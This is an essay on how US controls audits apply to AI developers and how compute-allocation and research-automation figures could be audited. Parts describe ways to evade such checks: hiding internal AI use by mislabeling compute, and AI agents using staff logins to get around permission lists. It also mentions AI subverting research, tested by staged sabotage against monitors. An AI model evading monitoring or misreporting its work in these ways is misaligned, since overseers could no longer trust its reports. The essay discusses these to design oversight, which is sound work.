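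The exemption the SEC proposed in May 2026 goes much further. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) would require an auditor's attestation only from "large accelerated filers", and would also make that group smaller. The agency estimates that 26.7% of registrants would be newly exempt, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. About 19% of companies filing on domestic forms would stay covered, but according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*, they account for 93.5% of the public float.

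George Georgiev, a law professor at the University of Miami, opposes the proposal in its current form. Georgiev (2026) argues that Congress meant the exemption for newly listed companies as a temporary on-ramp, while the SEC would make exemption the permanent default for most public companies. The best reply is that, measured by public float, most investors' money would remain in companies with audited controls. If the SEC adopts the rule, researchers will be able to study what happens when well over a thousand companies lose the audit at about the same time, but they still won't have any unaudited companies of the largest size.

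## What Section 404 already covers at AI developers that sell shares to the public

The leading AI developers are far bigger than most companies studied in research on Section 404(b), and most of them are now publicly traded or belong to a company that is. Section 404 applies to nearly every company that must file annual reports with the SEC. A company must file them if it lists on an exchange, completes a registered public offering or has widely held shares.

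| Developer | Position in December 2026 | Management's first report on controls | Auditor's first controls opinion, under current rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft | Listed for many years | Already annual | Already annual |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Listed in June 2026 | For 2027 | For 2027 |
| Anthropic | Listed in November 2026 | For 2027 | For 2027 |
| OpenAI | Not listed | None due | None due |

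Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have long reported effective controls, and their auditors have agreed.

Anthropic has only just listed. It ticked the box for a non-accelerated filer on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public. Non-accelerated filers are exempt from 404(b). Anthropic (2026) reported that the SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November and that the offering closed two days later, after investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion.

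A company going public doesn't have to assess its internal controls for the S-1. If management or the auditor already knows of a material weakness, the company normally lists it among the risks to investors. An S-1 that mentions none is weak evidence of good controls, because nobody has had to look for one. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives ten main takeaways from a close reading of the document, none about internal controls. That is even weaker evidence of good controls, since Mowshowitz writes mainly about AI risk.

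Anthropic's unusual ownership will matter to whoever audits its controls. The seven co-founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust of people with no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the directors. Two of the co-founders are the chief executive and the president, and under COSO an auditor has to judge whether the board is independent of management. The trust should help make the board independent, although Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

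According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors, OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through reporting by the journalist Ed Zitron, which the Financial Times verified. So an auditor has examined OpenAI's figures, but Section 404 does not require the company to have anyone report on its controls.

### The part of the compute record that auditors already test

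A developer records its compute spending mainly on two lines of its accounts, with the cost of serving paying customers under cost of revenue and the cost of training and experiments under research and development. A cloud provider's bill may not separate the two, and depreciation on the company's own chips doesn't either, so the developer has to divide the total itself, usually from records of what the chips were doing.

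Investors care how a developer splits its costs between serving customers and research because the split affects gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of delivering the product. A developer that moves customer costs into research reports a higher gross margin, even though its total spending is the same. Classification is therefore likely to be a relevant assertion for the auditor, who under 404(b) would have to test the controls over it. This could include testing whether staff correctly label jobs as customer service or research.

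The hypothetical developer has 220.8 million accelerator-hours in a quarter, at an assumed cost of $2 each. Half the hours serve customers, 21% go to researchers using its models internally, and revenue is $500 million. If compute is the only cost of revenue, the cost of revenue is $220.8 million and the gross margin is 55.8%. The two mistakes below each put 10 million accelerator-hours in the wrong category.

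| Mistake | Effect on the accounts | Effect on reported compute allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff label customer service as training | Gross margin rises to 59.8% | Customers' share falls from 50% to 45.5% |
| Staff label researchers' use of the company's models as training | None | Internal use falls from 21% to 16.5% |

The financial auditor has good reason to look for the first mistake. The second isn't an accounting error, because both categories belong in research and development, but it is the one that would matter to a government with a threshold for automated research.

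Section 404 covers the split between research and customer use but not how research use is divided. The auditor doesn't need to know how many hours went to pre-training, failed experiments, safety evaluations or AI agents writing code. Internal use is also harder to check than customer use. The developer bills customers for using a model, so the auditor can compare the bills with the usage records, and a customer who is overcharged will probably complain. When a researcher uses the same model, there may be no bill and nobody outside the company to complain.

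Audited accounts do cover some other facts about compute, such as large purchase commitments, which companies have to disclose in the notes. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. An outsider can use such figures to estimate how much computing power a developer will have, but not what it will do with it.

At the biggest companies, an error must also be very large to count as material. Alphabet makes more than $100 billion a year before tax, so the 5% rule of thumb gives a threshold above $5 billion. At $2 per accelerator-hour, $5 billion would pay for 2.5 billion hours, or about 285,000 chips running all year. Auditors use lower thresholds for single accounts, but a misclassified cluster could still be too small to matter to Alphabet's auditor even if it mattered a great deal to an AI regulator. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft also run AI alongside search, advertising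 and cloud services, so the compute costs in their accounts aren't only for AI.

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They are smaller companies that do little besides AI, so they show more clearly what accounts can reveal. Z.ai's listing document separates computing services from other research costs. Computing made up about 70% of the roughly 2.2 billion yuan the company spent on research in 2024. MiniMax's document separates the cost of cloud computing for training from researchers' pay.

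These figures come close to metric 13 in Chan and colleagues' list, which is compute costs as a share of R&D spending. A company that already publishes audited accounts could calculate that metric at little extra cost. But Z.ai's 70% doesn't show how much of the computing went to its own models doing research, because the figure would be the same whether people or AI agents had designed every experiment.

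Section 404 doesn't apply to either company. Accountants examine the financial figures in a Hong Kong listing document, but Hong Kong has no equivalent of the auditor's public opinion on internal controls.

### Disclosure controls

US public companies also have to maintain disclosure controls, which cover everything they must disclose in their securities filings. They are supposed to ensure that staff record and report this information on time, and that it reaches senior managers soon enough for them to decide what to disclose. Disclosure controls are broader than internal control over financial reporting, which is mostly about the accounts, because they also cover facts such as a lawsuit, a data breach or the loss of a major customer.

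Management has to evaluate its disclosure controls every quarter and publish a conclusion about whether they are effective. The chief executive and chief financial officer certify that they have done this. No auditor tests these disclosure controls. The auditor reads the rest of the annual report for conflicts with the accounts, but gives no assurance on it.

The SEC sometimes enforces these rules on matters far from accounting. In 2023 the video game company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle SEC charges, including one that it lacked adequate procedures for collecting and assessing employees' complaints of workplace misconduct. In the SEC's view, management needed this information to judge what to tell investors about the company's ability to keep its staff.

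The same reasoning could apply to research automation. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan in the S-1 is "closing the loop", meaning using its AI to help build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. If that is right, Anthropic's progress toward this goal is probably important to investors. A statement about it in an annual report would then need a process in which someone in engineering produces the figure, someone else checks it, and a lawyer or finance executive decides whether the wording is fair.

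This is the closest thing in current law to a control over automation figures, but it has two big gaps. First, no rule specifically requires a developer to include such a figure in its filings, and a company that publishes one on its website instead may keep it outside the process. Anthropic published its September 2026 snapshot of research automation and compute allocation on its website, before it was a public company. Second, if a developer does include a figure in its filings, outsiders have only the executives' word that the process behind it works.

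Disclosure controls do have one advantage over Section 404 for newly listed developers, which is that they apply from the first periodic report.

### When a newly listed developer needs a controls audit

A newly public company can leave both management's report on controls and the auditor's attestation out of its first annual report. After that, management must report every year, and whether an auditor must attest depends on the company's filer status.

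SEC rules make a company a "large accelerated filer" if, at the end of its financial year, it meets all of these tests:

- Its public float was at least $700 million on the last business day of its second quarter.
- It has been subject to SEC reporting for at least 12 months.
- It has filed at least one annual report.
- It doesn't qualify as a smaller reporting company because of low revenue.

Anthropic will not meet the second and third tests on 31 December 2026, when it will have been reporting for about six weeks. By 31 December 2027 it will have been reporting for more than 13 months and should have filed its annual report for 2026. The shares sold in the offering would be worth less than $700 million only if they lost more than 99% of their value by June 2027. Anthropic should therefore become a large accelerated filer on 31 December 2027. Its annual report for 2027 would be due 60 days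 later, on 29 February 2028, and would have to include its first controls opinion.

The exemption for emerging growth companies won't cover Anthropic, because it applies only below $1.235 billion in annual revenue and Anthropic had nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). SpaceX's revenue is also far above the limit. If SpaceX's financial year ends in December, its first controls opinion will be due at the same time as Anthropic's.

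This schedule is demanding for a company whose revenue grew twelvefold in 2025. Anthropic's S-1 came out 26 days after the third quarter ended and didn't include full results for that quarter. According to Mowshowitz, this was because Anthropic wasn't equipped to prepare them to the required standard so quickly.

### The SEC's proposal of 19 May 2026

The proposal to exempt more companies from 404(b) would change these dates, because it would make large accelerated filer status harder to reach.

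| | Current rules | Proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Public float for a large accelerated filer | $700 million | $2 billion, two years in a row |
| How the SEC measures the share price | On one day | Average over the last 10 trading days of the second quarter |
| Time as a reporting company | 12 months | 60 months in a row |
| Who needs a controls opinion | Large accelerated filers, and accelerated filers that aren't emerging growth companies | Large accelerated filers only |
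| Date of Anthropic's first controls opinion | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2031 |
| Date of SpaceX's first controls opinion | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2031 |

About 81% of public companies would be exempt, most of them because they are small. Anthropic and SpaceX would be exempt only because they are new, as would OpenAI. The law firm Cooley notes that the 60-month requirement would apply to every newly public company regardless of size. If OpenAI listed in spring 2027, its first controls opinion would move from the end of 2028 to the end of 2032.

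Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have predicted full automation of AI research in 2028, so the delay would cover the years when outsiders are likely to most want evidence about these companies' records. An auditor would still check how spending is split between research and cost of revenue, and might need to test some controls over usage logs because the logs are purely electronic. But a material weakness would become public only if management reported it.

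Foreign companies could face a stricter rule than American ones. The SEC would keep the $75 million threshold for foreign companies that file annual reports on Form 20-F, according to Cooley. A large foreign AI developer that listed in New York might therefore need an auditor's opinion on its internal controls years before Anthropic does.

The SEC's main argument is that the costs of being public discourage companies from listing. The number of companies filing annual reports on domestic forms fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024. People at the SEC's 2026 small business forum also complained that a single day's share price could bring a company under 404(b) with little warning. The $2 billion threshold follows an SEC roundtable in July 2025, where one participant suggested a market value of up to that amount and abolishing accelerated filer status. Cooley adds that a new company now has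 very little time to prepare, and that a five-year on-ramp would help it plan its spending. A company could still choose to buy a controls opinion if its investors wanted one, though few of the companies exempted in 2020 did.

The SEC itself acknowledges that the auditor's attestation makes management's reports on controls more reliable and can uncover weaknesses that management missed or misjudged.

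Georgiev, the law professor who opposes the proposal in its current form, calculates that about 1,600 companies would no longer need an auditor's opinion on their controls, 58% of those that now provide one. Some are very large. GE Vernova, an energy equipment company spun off from General Electric, has a public float of $144 billion and about 75,000 employees. It would become exempt because it has been reporting as a separate company for less than 60 months. Reddit, with a float of $21 billion, would also become exempt.

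Georgiev isn't reassured that the exempt companies make up only 6.5% of the total public float, because securities law protects the investors in each company. Someone who owns shares in an exempt company isn't protected by the audited controls at most other companies. The figure may also be out of date, since the SEC took its data on filer status from 2024 annual filings, before SpaceX and Anthropic went public. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), SpaceX initially raised $75 billion and Anthropic $81.3 billion, in the two largest offerings ever.

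Those offerings are also evidence against the idea that 404(b) keeps companies of this size from listing, although both companies went public after the SEC proposed the exemption and may have hoped to benefit from it. Georgiev considers the evidence on listings mixed at best, and cites studies that attribute the decline in small offerings mostly to weaker demand, the preferences of institutional investors, and the savings from combining several lines of business in one company (economies of scope).

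The legal dispute is over whether Congress or the SEC decides which companies are exempt. Section 404(c) exempts any company that is neither an accelerated nor a large accelerated filer "as defined by the Commission", so the SEC can widen the exemption by changing a definition. Georgiev doubts that Congress meant to delegate so much power. He cites the major questions doctrine, under which US courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic or political importance.

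The case for the exemption seems weakest for companies like Anthropic and SpaceX. Even if a controls audit and the related work cost several times the $4 million average for large companies in the SEC's survey, the expense would be trivial for a company that had just raised tens of billions of dollars. Allen's argument that control audits slow research at young companies without improving their accounts is better, but the average company in that study was worth $564 million, far less than Anthropic or SpaceX.

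At a minimum, Georgiev wants the SEC to let existing large accelerated filers keep that status and to set a much shorter waiting period for large spin-offs. Neither change would cover Anthropic or SpaceX, which aren't yet large accelerated filers and aren't spin-offs. To cover them, the SEC would also have to apply the shorter period to large initial offerings.

Comments closed on 20 July 2026, and the SEC had not adopted the proposal by the end of October. In one example in its release, final rules take effect on 1 August 2027. On that timetable, Anthropic and SpaceX would go straight into the exempt group and publish no controls opinion until early 2032. If the rules took effect after February 2028, each company would probably publish one opinion, for 2027, and could then stop until the 60 months ended.

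## Auditing the records of compute allocation

Section 404 gives auditors a reason to check how a developer separates customer costs from research costs, but no reason to check how it divides the research costs. Even the split between customer and research costs can be approximate. Anthropic's S-1 puts its compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, but only estimates the share that went to serving customers, at less than a third, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

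An audit of compute allocation would have to cover every category of use. It could follow the same steps as the audit of the restaurant chain's food costs. Suppose a developer has 100,000 accelerators, which provide 216 million accelerator-hours in a 90-day quarter, and its logs account for 200 million of those hours.

| Purpose | Hours in the log | Share of logged hours |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 90 million | 45% |
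| Training | 50 million | 25% |
| Experiments | 40 million | 20% |
| Internal use of its own models | 20 million | 10% |

The developer reports that internal use takes 10% of its compute. The true share is 12.5%, because 5 million hours of internal use were logged as serving customers, an error nobody at the company has noticed.

The auditor first decides how big an error has to be to matter. Financial auditors often use 5% of profit, but compute records have no profit figure, so the threshold depends on how readers will use the reported number. Suppose a regulator looks more closely at any developer whose internal use exceeds 12%. This developer would reach 12% at 24 million hours, so the auditor sets the threshold at 4 million hours, an error large enough to change the regulator's decision.

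### From a job to a published share

In a walkthrough, the auditor would follow one job through every step, from submission to the published report. Suppose a researcher submits a job that needs 512 accelerators and tags it as an experiment. The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to accelerators, finds enough free that night and starts the job. The job runs for 40 hours, so the meter records 512 × 40, or 20,480 accelerator-hours. Another program adds those hours to the total for experiments. At the end of the quarter, an analyst exports the totals and turns them into percentages, and an executive approves them for publication.

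When customers and staff use a finished model, they send requests to servers that run all day, so there is no single job to tag. Each request carries a key, a code that belongs to one account, and the developer divides the servers' hours among the keys. In this example, a research team set up its AI agents with an ordinary customer key because an internal key would have taken a week to get. The software sorts hours by type of key, so it recorded the agents' 5 million hours as serving customers.

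Developers have published little about how they record compute allocation. Research clusters often run Slurm, an open-source scheduler that records who submitted each job, which account to charge, which hardware the job got, and when it started and ended. A job's purpose has to come from the account or from a label that somebody adds. Cloud providers let customers label rented machines and break down the bill by label, but they don't check that the labels are true, and they generally charge for a machine even when it is idle.

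The recorded hours are probably good data, and the recorded purposes less so. Chan and colleagues write that companies still have to develop a system for classifying compute use. They suggest one classifier to tag the jobs submitted to a cluster and another to tag the logs of AI agents and internal chats. A classifier would have to be very accurate, because internal use is small compared with some other categories. If it caught all 25 million hours of internal use but also mislabeled 2% of the other 175 million hours as internal, it would add 3.5 million hours, and the company would report internal use as 14.25% of its compute instead of 12.5%.

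Dean and Larsen's proposed database would be easier to audit than a single total. Each entry shows the type of work, the user, the type of chip, the hours, the model and the data. In their illustration, a training run by one named researcher takes 96,000 hours, customers' requests are listed under the customers' keys, and staff use is listed under an internal key. An auditor could pick any entry and ask the person named in it what the work was for.

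### What could go wrong

The auditor would test the same five assertions as for food costs.

| Assertion | Likely error | Control that would catch it | Evidence the auditor would test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A job crashes and restarts, and the log counts some hours twice | Software flags any chip with two jobs at the same time | A sample of restarted jobs, and the flags that staff cleared |
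| Completeness | An engineer runs work directly on a machine, outside the scheduler | Monthly reconciliation of logged hours to the chip inventory and cloud invoices | The reconciliations, and power readings for chips that staff listed as idle |
| Accuracy | The meter uses the number of chips requested, not the number assigned | Automatic calculation from the scheduler's own records | Recalculation of a few jobs, and the list of people who can change the program |
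| Classification | A job carries the wrong purpose | The scheduler rejects blank tags, and someone outside the team reviews a sample each month | The same review, done again by the auditor, with the code each job ran |
| Cut-off | A job that runs past the last day of the quarter goes entirely into one quarter | Software splits jobs at midnight | Every large job running on that night |

Classification is the hardest of these, partly because of default tags. If a researcher leaves the purpose blank, the scheduler may fill in the team's usual one. Suppose 12 million of the 40 million experiment hours have default tags. If a third of those were really internal use, this alone would overstate experiment hours by 4 million. Rejecting jobs with blank tags helps, but people in a hurry tend to pick the first option on the list, so the auditor could check whether that option is chosen unusually often.

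Idle capacity is mainly a completeness problem. The developer logged 200 million of its 216 million hours, so 16 million are missing. During most of those hours, the chips were probably broken, being installed or waiting for work. But if all 16 million were internal use that bypassed the scheduler, internal use would be 36 million of the 216 million hours, or 16.7%, even before correcting the 5 million in the wrong category. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the chips were idle, such as repair records and power readings, since sustained full power would show that a chip was in use.

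A chip can also be idle while it is assigned to a job. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), research work tends to use chips less efficiently than final training runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Someone has to decide whether to record those hours as experiments or as idle time.

Clusters that serve both customers and staff create a different problem, because the developer has to choose a rule for dividing the hours. Suppose a pool of servers ran for 30 million hours, and staff sent 2% of the requests but accounted for 20% of the output because their agents asked for long answers. Dividing the hours by share of requests assigns staff 600,000 hours, while dividing them by share of output assigns staff 6 million. The difference is larger than the auditor's threshold. Output seems the better basis,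 since long answers take more computing, but an auditor with only the company's rule to check against couldn't call either result wrong.

Some jobs change purpose while they are running. An experiment that goes well may become the training run for the next model, and the company then has to decide whether to reclassify its earlier hours as training. The amounts can be large, because final training runs are a small part of research computing. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax over slightly later periods. Outsiders can't see how companies separate training from experiments. Epoch AI combined OpenAI's 2024 spending on training and research compute into a single $5 billion figure because it didn't know how the company distinguished them.

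Tags often need correcting afterwards, so the company can't forbid changes, but it could require a written reason and a second person's approval. The auditor would look hardest at changes made after the quarter ended, especially if they moved hours out of internal use when the total was near 12%. Management override would probably take this form, since an executive who wants a lower number can change the tags without touching the chips or the meter.

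Dean and Larsen take that risk seriously. They argue that their own basic method isn't robust enough to verify an AI slowdown, because companies would be under pressure to exploit its loopholes, and that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, it would be 12 million hours in this example, three times the auditor's threshold. An error that size couldn't hide the slowdown in their illustration, which cuts research on AI capabilities from 66% of compute to 20%, but it could easily hide whether a company is above or below a 12% line.

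### Checking the total from outside

Auditors prefer evidence that comes from outside the company. For compute, the best source is often the cloud provider, whose own records show which machines it rented out and for how long. Cloud partners own virtually all of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google, Meta and SpaceX mostly use their own chips, so an auditor there would have to rely more on purchase records, physical counts and electricity bills.

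Epoch AI uses public information to estimate how much compute each developer has. It gives the totals in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing capacity.

| Developer | Estimate for the end of 2025 | 90% range | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Whether its published power figures cover only computing equipment |
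| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Its share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | The power figure comes from an OpenAI memo to investors |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | How many of Meta's chips run its advertising and content recommendations |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million | How much of a new data centre was running |

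These estimates could help an auditor notice that a developer had left out a whole data centre, but they are too rough to reveal much else. The top of Anthropic's range is about twice the bottom, while the unexplained hours in the example are only 7% of capacity. The estimates also don't account for how often the chips are idle or show how each developer divides them between purposes.

Epoch AI checked its estimate of OpenAI's compute, which was based on electrical power, against a second estimate based on the company's reported cloud spending. The two methods gave similar figures for the end of 2025 (1.74 million and 1.64 million) but differed by about a third for the end of 2024 (384,000 and 506,000). An auditor with access to the invoices should get a much more accurate figure.

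It is also unclear which compute belongs in the total. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Anthropic may be unable to move those chips to research. Including or excluding such arrangements could change Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10% to 25%. In the example, adding 20 million hours on a partner's servers would lower the internal share from 10% to 9.1% without any change in the research department.

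Companies also rent chips from one another. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 chips. Auditors examining both companies for that quarter would need to check that the chip-hours after the handover appeared only in Anthropic's record.

### What each opinion would have caught

The 5 million hours would have a different chance of coming to light in each kind of engagement.

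| Type of work | Would it catch the error? | Would it produce the right share? |
|---|---|---|
| Figures opinion with reasonable assurance | Almost certainly | Yes, once the developer sorts the hours again |
| Figures conclusion with limited assurance | Perhaps | Only if the auditor's questions lead to more work |
| Controls opinion on the last day of the quarter | Yes, if the agents were still using the customer key | No |
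| Controls report covering the whole quarter | Probably | No |

For the opinion on the figures, the auditor worries mainly that internal use may have been recorded under the other three categories, which total 180 million hours. The threshold is 4 million hours, or one in 45. If that many hours are wrong and the auditor picks hours at random, tracing each to the person or account behind it, 134 picks give a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong hour. The real error is 5 million hours, or one in 36, so the chance that all 134 picks miss it is (35/36)¹³⁴, about 2%.

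The auditor would typically find about four misclassified hours in a sample of 134. That is enough to show that the reported share is unreliable but not enough to correct it, since the true number of misclassified hours could be anywhere from about 1.5 million to 13 million. The auditor would probably ask the developer to identify every employee with a customer key and reclassify the hours. If the developer did so and published a share of 12.5%, it would get a clean opinion on its figures, and the regulator would learn that the company was over the threshold.

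With limited assurance, the auditor would depend on noticing something odd. Customers actually used 85 million hours, but the log shows 90 million, so serving appears to take about 6% more computing than their usage would justify. An alert auditor might ask why, and the company might sincerely answer that its new model is slower.

An auditor testing controls might ask in the walkthrough what happens if a researcher uses the model the way a customer does. They would learn that any employee can create a customer key and that nobody compares the owners of customer keys with the staff list. This flaw in the control's design would be a material weakness because it could let more than 4 million hours be misclassified. But the regulator couldn't learn from the controls opinion whether internal use was 10.5% or 15%.

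As at the restaurant chain, a late repair could hide earlier errors. If the developer closed the loophole at the start of the third month, the auditor could still issue a clean opinion on controls as of the quarter's last day, even though the published share contained two months of errors. A report on controls over the whole quarter, like a SOC 2 Type 2 report, would suit a quarterly share better.

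The ordinary audit of the accounts might also find this error, because the error inflates the cost of serving customers. At $2 an hour, 5 million hours cost $10 million. An error in the same proportion, 2.5%, would be far bigger at a large developer. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, so the error there would be nearly $250 million.

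A developer that wanted to hide internal use would therefore do better to label it as experiments, which leaves the accounts unchanged and is harder to disprove. An auditor can easily establish that a key belongs to an employee, but will find it much harder to determine whether an AI agent's night of work adjusting a training program counts as internal use or an experiment. Sampling more records won't settle the question unless the two categories are defined.

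### The missing criteria

The closest thing to criteria for compute allocation is a set of rules for counting the compute that went into a single model, which governments need because some laws apply only above a certain amount. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles. A developer should count all the money and compute it uses on a project, including abandoned branches, but may leave out free open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. It may use reasonable estimates, and must produce an itemised, auditable report that justifies them. Laws should set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and regulators should update the rules regularly.

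The main aim is to make the count hard to manipulate. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model but left out much of the work behind it. They also criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for leaving out discarded branches.

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also explains how to count compute under the EU AI Act. Its general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but it allows exceptions that Casper and colleagues would not.

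| Compute spent on | Casper and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Training a "teacher" model whose answers help train the new one | Count | May leave out |
| Generating training data that the developer then discards | Count | Count, unless the data is public |
| Research that leads to better training methods | Grey area | May leave out, if only people learned from it |
| Evaluating the model | Count, unless the only purpose is to reduce risks to society | May leave out |
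| Training the model to refuse criminal requests | May leave out, with a justification | Count |

An auditor could work with either set of rules, but a developer could get quite different totals from them. The rules don't need a method for dividing a company's compute between purposes, so they don't include one. The Commission's exception for research is especially hard to use for this, because it covers compute that improves a model only through lessons that humans learn. If an AI agent runs the experiment, reads the result and designs the next one, it is unclear whether the exception still applies.

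The European Commission does offer one useful link to the job log. A developer can estimate training compute as:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* is how long they ran in seconds, *H* is their peak speed, and *U* is the average share of that speed they achieved. *N* × *L* is accelerator-hours converted to seconds. If the developer used all 50 million training hours for one model, on H100 chips at half their peak speed, the total would be about 8.9 × 10²⁵ operations. The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%, so the true total could be as high as 1.16 × 10²⁶. That is above the 10²⁶ threshold in New York's RAISE Act, although New York has its own definition of what to count.

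A 30% margin may be reasonable for a model that is still in training, but it would be too wide to catch the error in the example. The developer reported 20 million hours of internal use when the true figure was 25 million, or 25% more. An auditor applying the Commission's margin would have to accept the reported figure.

Criteria for allocation would also need to specify the denominator. The same 20 million hours are 18% of the developer's research compute, 10% of its logged compute and 9.3% of its capacity. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research took about 12% of its AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July 2026 and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Both would be smaller as shares of all its compute. A company that reports on a single week could also choose a flattering one. Anthropic plans to have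 its embedded evaluators monitor these metrics, which would help prevent this.

The unit of measurement matters even more. Epoch AI counts one of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips as 2.53 H100s, and its figures imply that one of Amazon's Trainium2 chips equals about 0.66. If all the internal use ran on Trainium2 chips and everything else ran on GB200s, the developer's internal share would be 10% of accelerator-hours but under 3% of computing capacity. Few companies would divide their chips so neatly, but many use several kinds. Alphabet's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025, and Epoch AI couldn't tell whether that meant half the electrical power, half the dollars or half the capacity.

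Even good criteria would need to change. Casper and colleagues want regulators to revisit the rules every three to six months because AI development changes so quickly. Frequent changes to the criteria would make it hard to compare compute shares between quarters, which is the comparison a regulator most needs to detect a shift towards internal use. Companies deal with changes in accounting standards partly by recalculating earlier years under the new rules. A developer could do the same with its compute shares, but only if it had kept the original record of each job and not just the totals.

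## Auditing the records of research automation

A developer's compute records start from software that counts the hours each chip runs. Research automation has no such direct measure, so the developer has to work out its extent from the traces that AI agents leave on its systems and from what staff say when asked.

A controls opinion is most useful when working controls would make the figure right, or nearly right. If the restaurant chain's invoice matching works, its food costs should be about right. Six measures of automation differ widely in how accurate working controls would make them. Five are among the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose, and the sixth is the share of code written by AI.

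| Measure | Record | Main control | Would working controls make the figure right? | Suits a controls opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What AI may do without approval | Access settings | Software refuses anything not on the list | Nearly | Yes |
| Share of code written by AI | Code repository, with a label on each change | The coding tool adds the label itself | Yes, once the criteria fix the denominator | Yes |
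| Researchers' time | Activity log from tracking software | Spot checks on how the software sorts activities | Only for time at a screen | Yes, for a narrow claim |
| Incidents of AI subverting research | Incident log | Staged sabotage attempts that test the monitors | No, because nobody can count undetected incidents | Only for the monitoring |
| AI involvement in major decisions | A form that staff fill in at sign-off | No sign-off without a form | No, because the main answer is an opinion | No |
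| Staff views on productivity | Survey answers | Same questions for everyone, and no edits afterwards | No | No |

### What AI may do without approval

A permission list sets out which actions AI agents may take and what approval each needs. For example, an agent might be free to start any experiment under 1,000 accelerator-hours, need a manager's approval for larger ones, and have no access to the software that monitors it.

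Most of the raw record of what AI agents are permitted to do already exists, because an agent needs credentials to do anything and the access settings determine which credentials work. According to Chan and colleagues, companies still have to decide which actions matter, collect the permissions from different teams and update the list regularly.

An auditor can test this list by, for example, having a test agent request 2,000 accelerator-hours without approval, which the software should refuse. The auditor would also compare the published list with the actual settings and check who changed the settings during the quarter. The most likely gap is an agent that uses a staff member's login, so that the system applies the person's permissions. To find such agents, the auditor could search for human accounts that start 200 jobs an hour or work through the night.

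Human approval is harder to test. Suppose one manager approved 400 requests in an hour, or one every nine seconds. The list would correctly show that these actions need human approval, but the manager can't have read the requests. The restaurant chain's supervisors failed in the same way when they approved invoices in batches. An auditor should check how long approvals take and how often managers refuse.

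Even an accurate list doesn't show how much research AI does. Agents with permission to start experiments may have started two or 20,000 last quarter.

### The share of code written by AI

The share of code written by AI is the automation figure that companies publish most readily. Alphabet's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of Google's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

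Anthropic's leaders have also said publicly that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code. This figure and the 80% figure can both be right, because the 90% includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines merged to production that the company's software could attribute to Claude. People didn't write all of the remaining 20% either, because ordinary software generates some files automatically.

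Suppose a developer merges 10 million lines of code into its main codebase in a month. AI wrote 8 million, people typed 1 million and ordinary software generated 1 million. Staff also kept 5 million lines of scripts and experimental code outside the main codebase, and AI wrote 4.8 million of those. The merged lines arrived in 20,000 separate changes, of which 13,000 contained only AI-written code.

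| What the developer counts | Calculation | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| All merged lines | 8 ÷ 10 | 80% |
| Merged lines, leaving out automatically generated ones | 8 ÷ 9 | 89% |
| The same, plus scripts and experimental code | 12.8 ÷ 14 | 91% |
| Merged changes that contain only AI-written code | 13,000 ÷ 20,000 | 65% |

All four shares are correct, so an auditor could object to one only if the audit criteria specified the denominator. Without a specified denominator, Google's 75% and Anthropic's 80% also don't show which company has automated more.

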